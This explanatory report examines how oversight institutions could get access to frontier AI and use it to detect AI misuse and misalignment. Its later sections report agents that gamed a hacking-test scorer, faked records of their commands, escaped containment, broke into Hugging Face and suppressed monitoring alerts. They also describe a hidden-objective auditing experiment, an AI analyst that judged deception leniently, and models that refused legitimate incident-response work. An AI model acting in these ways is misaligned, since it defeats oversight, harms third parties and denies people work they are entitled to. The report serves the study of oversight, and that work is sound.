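OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which is now part of its security product Daybreak. It has two levels above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue makes some models refuse less often when a user is doing defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for testing a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. Access to the strongest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few customers would get it at first.

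Individuals who want Blue need a paid plan and a physical security key, and OpenAI turns off password sign-in for their accounts. They must also pass an identity check that includes government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals cannot apply for Red. Organisations must describe their security work, keep the tools for internal use, and test only systems they own or have permission to test. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

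Under these rules a newsroom could probably study spyware from a source's phone with the source's consent, but it could not probe a ministry's server. The programme is meant to protect computers, so an institution that wants a stronger model for reading budgets has no reason to apply. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September 2026, including defence and law enforcement organisations. OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access and support for defenders of essential services, including state and local governments and nonprofits. A nonprofit newsroom might get help securing its own network this way.

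The contract lets OpenAI suspend a customer without a refund whenever it decides this is necessary to protect its services or its business. A newspaper that used Daybreak while investigating OpenAI would have to trust the company not to misuse that clause.

Applicants who fail verification may have no way to contest the decision. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher reported being rejected after passing the outside identity check, although a colleague on the same team had been accepted. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not explain or override the result, and that the programme did not support retries or appeals. One complaint doesn't show how often the system makes mistakes, but a mistaken rejection is hard to correct without retries or appeals.

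OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse, and that the checks work alongside other safeguards.

### A tier system for oversight institutions

Both companies sort users by how much hacking help they need. A system for overseers would also have to provide early access to strong general-purpose models, with the hacking blocked. It might look like this:

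| Tier | What users get | Who could have it | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Released models with standard refusals | Anyone | Ordinary terms of service |
| Overseer | The newest general models, including unreleased ones, with hacking and weapons work blocked | Courts, committee members of every party, audit offices, approved newsrooms and watchdogs | Physical keys, automated monitoring, confirmation by the institution |
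| Specialist | Fewer refusals for one kind of technical work | Named experts on a particular inquiry | Two approvals, an isolated workspace, an end date |
| Inspection only | Test results and usage logs | Legislators and auditors with permission to see secrets | Secure rooms, a record of who saw what |

In the overseer tier, the institution could confirm its users' identities, so the vendor would know that an account belonged to a court but not which clerk used it. A press association could do the same for a reporter in exile who works under a false name or has no valid passport.

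Applicants should be able to describe their purpose broadly. "Oversight of energy spending" is enough for the vetter, and describing a particular bribe could warn the suspect. Applicants to the specialist tier need to give more detail, because a reviewer can't judge whether someone needs help with attack code without knowing how they will use it.

Small groups would find the security requirements hardest to meet. A newsroom with six staff may have no one who can set up an isolated workspace. Several newsrooms could share one run by a university or a press association, though an attacker who got into it might see all their work.

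*Appeals* need written reasons, a deadline and a reviewer who did not make the original decision. An urgent appeal should take only days, because a reversal that comes after the vote or trial is too late to help the applicant.

For *revocation*, it helps to treat a person and an institution differently. If somebody steals an aide's account, the vendor should close it at once. Cutting off a whole committee should require evidence against the committee, and moving it to a lower tier would usually be enough. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI does something similar with individuals, who lose their special access if they don't set up a physical key but can still use ChatGPT. An emergency suspension could expire after a few days unless an independent reviewer extended it, which would limit the harm from an order like the one that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June.

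### Who does the vetting

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a national regulator, rather than the platform, decides which researchers may see a very large online platform's internal data to study risks to society. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. If a researcher stops meeting the conditions, the regulator can end their access after giving them a chance to respond.

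The law covers data rather than the use of AI models, but its conditions would work fairly well for universities and research groups. Most newspapers would not count as research organisations, so they would need their own criteria. A legal right to access also takes time to enforce. The European Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

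In the United States, members of Congress and federal judges can see classified information without a security clearance because of the office they hold. An opposition senator therefore does not need to pass a background check run by the president's officials. But her staff need clearances, and executive agencies carry out the investigations. If access to frontier AI followed the same pattern, members would have the right to use a model, while the executive could delay access for the aides who do most of their work.

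A president can also take clearances away. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearances held by a list of opponents and critics. The list included Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued him for fraud, and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Vetting by AI companies avoids this problem, but a company could use security as a pretext to refuse access to newspapers that criticise it.

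Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could also vet overseers, but whoever appoints its leaders could influence it. Having several vetters may be safer, such as a court-appointed panel, a legislative office run by both parties and a press or university association.

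With several vetters, the rule for combining their decisions matters. Suppose that each of three vetters has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant and a 2% chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous one, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Good applicant rejected | Dangerous applicant accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Two approvals needed | 10.4% | 0.1% |

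Approval from one of the three vetters would be enough for the overseer tier, where the greater danger is that someone powerful excludes a critic. The specialist tier would be better suited to two approvals, since a mistake there could put a hacking tool in the wrong hands. Political pressure could make all three vetters reject the same person, so the protection would be weaker than it appears from these figures.

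### Monitoring without reading the questions

A developer often can't recognise an attack from one message. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then ask in a later one about remote access or which security tools could detect it. Either question could be innocent on its own, so the developer has to connect them.

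The simplest way to detect attacks spread over many requests is to keep the conversations. Anthropic began requiring business customers who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. It expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting such attacks. It has since softened the rule for eligible businesses. If a newsroom's questions are stored for 30 days, a court could order Anthropic to hand them over during that time, or a hacker could steal them.

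OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an alternative that the company has been testing. Conversations stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer can unlock them. Software looks for suspicious patterns across the conversations and sends OpenAI the type and severity of any problem, without the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the conversation if it appeals.

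This would suit a court or an investigating committee much better, though it has gaps. The company would still learn something about a committee's inquiry from a severe alert about hacking on its account. Human reviewers see any images the system flags as possible child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings, because the law requires OpenAI to report such material. A reporter investigating abusers might trigger this review. The system also covers only eligible business customers and programmers' accounts, so it doesn't protect a freelance reporter with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. Institutions would need an outside expert to confirm that it works as OpenAI describes.

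Someone still has to investigate the alerts. A court could give them to a judge not involved in the case, and a newspaper to a senior editor outside the team working on the story. The reviewer would see the conversation and tell the vendor only whether it was legitimate. This works for stolen accounts and rogue employees but not for misuse the reviewer ordered, so a severe or repeated alert should also go to one of the outside vetters, who could inspect the conversation under a duty of secrecy.

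### Tight restriction or better defences

The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, argued in June 2026 that tight limits on access were the wrong long-term answer to Mythos. It said the limits concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. It also doubts that they can last, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. If he is right, anyone could download a model like Mythos within about a year. The Center would rather put money and attention into fixing software faster, and it criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency.

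Anthropic made a similar forecast but drew a different conclusion. In early June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. It saw the delay as a chance for defenders to find and fix flaws first. It wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise describes a limited "defender's window".

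The Stimson Center and Anthropic disagree mostly about how long to restrict a model and what to do in the meantime. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and in October it opened a three-tier programme to security professionals who qualify. The 10,000 flaws are a reason for caution, because attackers with the same model could have found many of them too. But a flaw that nobody repairs remains dangerous, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching what the models found.

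Oversight institutions have a particular reason to want short restrictions. A committee that gets a model six months after the White House may find that the money is spent and the officials have left, whereas a bank that gets one six months late can still patch its software, though it is at risk in the meantime. The case for holding back Mythos was based on its hacking ability, which a committee reading budgets does not need. Developers could give overseers a version with hacking blocked on the day the government gets the full model. They could also require a public explanation every 90 days for anything else withheld from overseers.

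## Whether equipped institutions could find AI misuse or misaligned systems

Even if courts, committees, auditors and newsrooms got the newest models on the same day as the government, the models could help them only with evidence they had or could obtain, and misuse leaves different evidence from misalignment.

People who misuse AI leave much the same traces as people who misuse anything else. A minister who wants AI to compile files on opposition politicians has to ask somebody to set up the system, pay a vendor, and pass the results to somebody who will act on them. That produces orders, invoices and witnesses, mostly outside the AI system. A misaligned system may leave no such traces. Nobody ordered its behaviour, so there is no order to leak, and the developer may know as little about it as the public does. The only evidence may be in transcripts of the system's work, its behaviour during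 tests, or the numbers inside the model.

| Evidence | Misuse it could reveal | Misalignment it could reveal | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and payments | Who bought a system, and for what stated purpose | Almost none | Auditors and committees, and reporters if the records are public |
| Witnesses | Orders, motives, cover-ups | Only what staff have noticed | Courts and committees by subpoena, reporters if the witness is willing |
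| Usage logs | Who asked for what | Actions nobody requested | The agency or vendor, courts by order, others by consent or leak |
| Transcripts with the model's reasoning | Whether the model recognised an order as unlawful | Why the system acted as it did | The developer, courts by order, invited investigators |
| Tests of the model | Whether it obeys unlawful orders | Bad behaviour that appears only in some situations | Anyone for released models, invited testers for internal ones |
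| Training data and internals | Deliberate tampering, such as a secret loyalty | An aim the model conceals | The developer and invited investigators |

User access helps most with contracts, testimony and logs, which are hard to review only because of their volume. It also lets a newsroom put 5,000 questions to a released chatbot and have another model grade the answers, which might expose a slant or a weak safeguard. Examining an unreleased model, its training data or its raw reasoning requires inspection access.

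Reporters sometimes get usage logs from a source. In January 2020, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times revealed that police forces were using Clearview AI, a face recognition tool that searched billions of photographs copied from websites. When officers ran her photograph at her request, Clearview, which could see their searches, phoned them to ask whether they were talking to the press. Hill had no access to the search records. In 2021, BuzzFeed News reported on leaked records of searches by staff at more than 1,800 public agencies. Some officials learned only from its reporters that their employees had used the tool. The records included the number of searches but not whose faces officers had looked for, so they proved unauthorised use but not how much harm it did. A language model could have helped the reporters write to the agencies and sort the replies, but it couldn't have supplied the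 records.

### Logging the government's use of AI

Forethought proposes that US law require agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. It also wants software to automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to congressional committees or a body like the FISA court, which supervises foreign intelligence surveillance in secret. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they think out loud and create records that other AI systems can check.

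If logs counted as federal records, agencies would need permission from the National Archives to destroy them, and the public could request them, subject to exemptions. The president's own records fall under a different law, and the public cannot request those until years after the president leaves office.

The FBI's searches of intercepted communications are a precedent for finding misuse through records. Government lawyers audited the FBI's recorded searches and reported violations to the FISA court. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches, some of them about people arrested during protests. Nobody could have counted these searches if the FBI hadn't recorded them. But the executive branch did the auditing, and the public couldn't read the opinion until more than a year after the court wrote it.

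A logging system for AI would need about six steps:

1. *Record.* For each task, the system saves the user's identity, the instructions, the model version, the files it opened, its reasoning and its actions.
2. *Copy.* It immediately sends a copy somewhere that neither the agency's staff nor the AI can alter.
3. *Screen.* Software applies fixed rules, such as flagging any search on a legislator that has no case number, and a language model looks for problems the rules miss.
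4. *Review.* Staff with security clearances read the flagged entries and dismiss the innocent ones.
5. *Report.* They send the rest to a judge, or to committee members of both parties at the same time.
6. *Respond.* The judge or committee demands an explanation and, if necessary, holds a hearing or orders the agency to stop.

A committee could receive such reports now if the agency agreed to send them. An ordinary court could do little with one until somebody sued. The FISA court is a better model because it already requires the government to report violations of the surveillance orders it approves.

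The number of reviewers the system needs would depend mostly on false alarms. Suppose a department logs a million tasks a month, 10 of them abuses. If the screening catches nine of the abuses and wrongly flags one lawful task in a thousand, reviewers receive about 1,009 flags, fewer than 1% of them correct. Checking each flag for half an hour would take about 500 hours a month, or three full-time staff. One department could easily afford this, but 20 such departments would need about 60 reviewers with clearances. A committee that received the raw flags would probably soon stop reading them. Reviewers could do better by looking for patterns, since 40 searches on members of one party are more suspicious than any one of those searches.

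Deciding who should hold the log is harder. An agency could edit it, a vendor would learn the government's secrets, and a committee would get sensitive files on ordinary citizens. One solution is to leave the text with the agency and give an outside body, such as the National Archives or the Government Accountability Office, a *fingerprint* of each entry, which is a short code calculated from the text. Changing one word changes the code, so the outside body can detect an edit later, but it can't reconstruct the text from the code. If the entries are also numbered consecutively, a deletion leaves a gap in the numbers.

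Fingerprints don't help if an official uses a system that keeps no log. Auditors could look for unlogged use by comparing the log with the vendor's bills. If a department paid for 5 billion tokens and its log shows 4 billion, a fifth of the tokens are missing from the log. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines gets no such bill, so auditors would have to check how long the machines had been running.

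The AI system itself may also interfere with the log. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The same month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, recommended that companies protect monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure (METR, *Updates*).

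### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein, Trenton Bricken and colleagues, March 2025) describes the clearest experiment on how access affects an audit. Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked other researchers to find it. The aim concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The model learned to pursue high scores in general, and it even exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents.

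Four teams had three days to investigate a model, knowing that something might be wrong with it but not what. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, using prompts designed to expose the aim, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret.

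The result fits the idea that auditors need inspection access, but one failed team is weak evidence. If the teams were equally able and one was bound to fail, the team with the least access had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The experiment also made training data unusually useful, because the documents described the biases explicitly. If a model developed a bad aim by accident, its training data might contain no such documents, and a real auditor may not know whether there is anything to find.

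Since then, researchers have tried to automate this kind of audit. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported that a single AI agent with inspection tools found the same model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Agents built on late 2026 models would probably do better, but they would still need a developer to give them access to the model being audited.

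Developers have given METR much deeper access than a subscription provides. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let METR test the systems they use to monitor their own agents. Each test took three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities.

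### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, shows how evidence of misalignment emerges outside an experiment. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
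|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes in a shared software store | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| About 26 May | An agent uses the notes and reaches the internet | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to agents misusing the store during a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had gained administrator control of the store | The responders, though senior staff do not grasp what the notes mean |
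| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The public, but not who did it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | |
| 19 July | A new alert reveals unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies compare what they have found | Both companies |
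| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |

Comparing private records from OpenAI and Hugging Face revealed a connection between OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords in files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

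OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Its software raised alerts in June and early July, but the people who looked into them treated the problem as a fault in a test that they could fix. Automatic reports to an outside body would have helped only if somebody there had understood why agents passing notes to each other was alarming.

### What METR was given and what it found

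OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days of work at OpenAI. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. OpenAI did not pay them, but it covered the computing power for the analysis, worth about $400,000 at its list prices.

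The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had helped each other cheat on the hacking test, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the test's designers estimated that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to attack in the intended way. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026).

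Hugging Face's server records could show which files the agents took, but the agents' written reasoning showed why they took them. The motive affects how to prevent another attack. If a person had told the agents to steal the files, the remedy would be to punish that person. Agents that attack a company to cheat on a test need different training and stronger barriers.

More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, showing one command when the agent had run another. The cases investigators saw were crude experiments and easy to notice, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to fool people rather than the scorer. But anyone who relies on an AI system's transcripts as evidence now has to check whether the system could have altered them.

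OpenAI set limits on the investigation. It mainly covered 7–13 July, so it left out the earlier incidents in training and the events of 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research computers. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI had locked away the unreleased model behind most of the attack, so they could not question it either. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

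### Congress and California

Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Hawley also held a hearing on 30 September. He said Altman declined an invitation to appear (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

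METR's president, Chris Painter, was one witness who did appear, and his organisation had seen the transcripts with OpenAI's permission. In the House, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued the company 47 days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. He also argues that its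 conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. The court has not yet tested the allegations. The gap between 80 and 27 could mean that OpenAI concealed incidents or that it considered most of the incidents too minor to publish. California can now use discovery to demand the underlying records, which would help settle which explanation is right.

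Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a civil society group, had sued even earlier. On 29 September, it asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". If the case proceeds, this small organisation could obtain evidence that senators had requested by letter.

In an article described in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI write that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to conduct such inquiries. They would rather not rely on lawsuits or developers' goodwill, so they propose an agency modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The new agency could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in groups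 such as METR. Investigations would start only after certain kinds of incident, and the law would protect some confidential information.

Developers may tell such an agency less than they would tell a friendly researcher. According to an analysis published by LawAI, where Arnold and Llerena work, companies may hold back confidential information from Germany's new AI security institute if it could pass that information to regulators. The two kinds of inquiry into OpenAI suggest that both are useful. METR got the agents' raw reasoning within weeks by invitation, while California got a count of incidents that OpenAI had not volunteered to the public. A crash-style investigator would need the power to demand evidence when a developer doesn't invite it in, or when the invitation is as limited as METR's, which covered only one week in July.

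### What a reporter or a court could have learned alone

Before 16 July, a reporter had little chance of discovering the attack. The agents left public traces, including datasets they had uploaded to Hugging Face, and a model that searched new uploads every day might have noticed that these were odd. But Hugging Face hosts a vast number of files, and connecting a strange upload to OpenAI required private records from one of the companies. An OpenAI engineer willing to contact a reporter would have been more useful than a frontier model.

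After OpenAI published its report, a newsroom could have used AI to build a timeline from the documents, showing that staff had seen agents using the message board weeks before OpenAI resumed its tests. The AI could also have compiled every loss of control that OpenAI had disclosed. That list would have roughly matched the 27 public incidents, and the newsroom would have had no way of knowing about the other 50 or more.

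A court would have learned nothing until somebody sued. It could then order OpenAI to preserve the transcripts and the model, appoint a technical expert, and question the staff who decided not to stop the June test. The expert could rerun the model under slightly different conditions, for example with only solvable tasks, to see whether it still tried to cheat. The Decoder reported that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A judge could in principle order that too, but OpenAI would probably resist handing over a dangerous model, with some justification. Even the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was one of four organisations that disclosed serious containment failures that summer.

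### Models that are harder to monitor

The July investigation worked because the agents wrote down their reasoning. Future investigators may not have a record they can rely on. According to Boone, OpenAI published research in November that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites the finding in his lawsuit. A more capable model might work out a plan without writing it down, or write reasoning that hides it.

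In July, agents discussed their plans openly even while faking records to fool the scorer. But Forethought's hope that AI will be easy to audit depends partly on models continuing to write out their reasoning. A law requiring agencies to log that reasoning would be less useful if models wrote little of it down.

Detecting misuse depends less on whether the model explains itself. If an official asks a model to list journalists who have criticised the minister, the log contains the request and the resulting list even if the model gives no explanation. An overseer could therefore look for misuse using instructions, outputs and actions. Looking for misalignment would increasingly require running the model in many test situations or examining its internals, and both require inspection access and rare skills. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for this kind of work, more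 than 13 times what the Library of Congress requested for its AI platform.

### Using AI to investigate AI

Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so METR and Redwood delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, mainly running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity. noze quotes the investigators' warning that they "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied". The investigators saw no outright lies, but they saw lenient judgements. One agent in the incident had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The AI that analysed this transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI suggested that the first had made it sound too worrying.

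Larger incidents would make investigators even more dependent on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Hawley's subcommittee that companies could one day run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He predicts that people will then rely on explanations written by AI to understand what is happening (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). If the cost of analysis rose in proportion to group size, investigating a group 100 times larger would cost about $40 million in computing power.

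Investigators can reduce the risk of relying on a biased AI by using models from different developers. Suppose each of two models misses 20 of every 100 serious events. If their misses are independent, only about four events get past both. If the second model also misses three-quarters of the events the first one misses, 15 get past both, and the second model has added little. The real overlap is unknown, and it could be large because developers train models on similar text with similar methods. Investigators can measure it by planting transcripts with known problems and counting how many get past both models.

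They should also read some transcripts themselves. False records appeared in 7% of the transcripts, so a random sample of 50 would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of those transcripts. It would have had only a 4% chance of including a particular transcript, such as the only one in which an agent explained a plan to deceive its developers. Reading a sample by hand is therefore a good way to check whether AI has misjudged something common, but it will probably miss something rare.

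Using a rival's model would be difficult in practice, because OpenAI would be unlikely to want its agents' raw reasoning on Anthropic's servers. Investigators could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on a computer at OpenAI's offices. That model might be worse at spotting problems than the model under investigation, but it would not have been involved in the incident.

Investigators also need a model that won't refuse the work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of Hugging Face's work on the July attack. Before the next incident, a court's expert or a committee's investigator could test several models on the records of an old attack and arrange any special permission they need from the developers.
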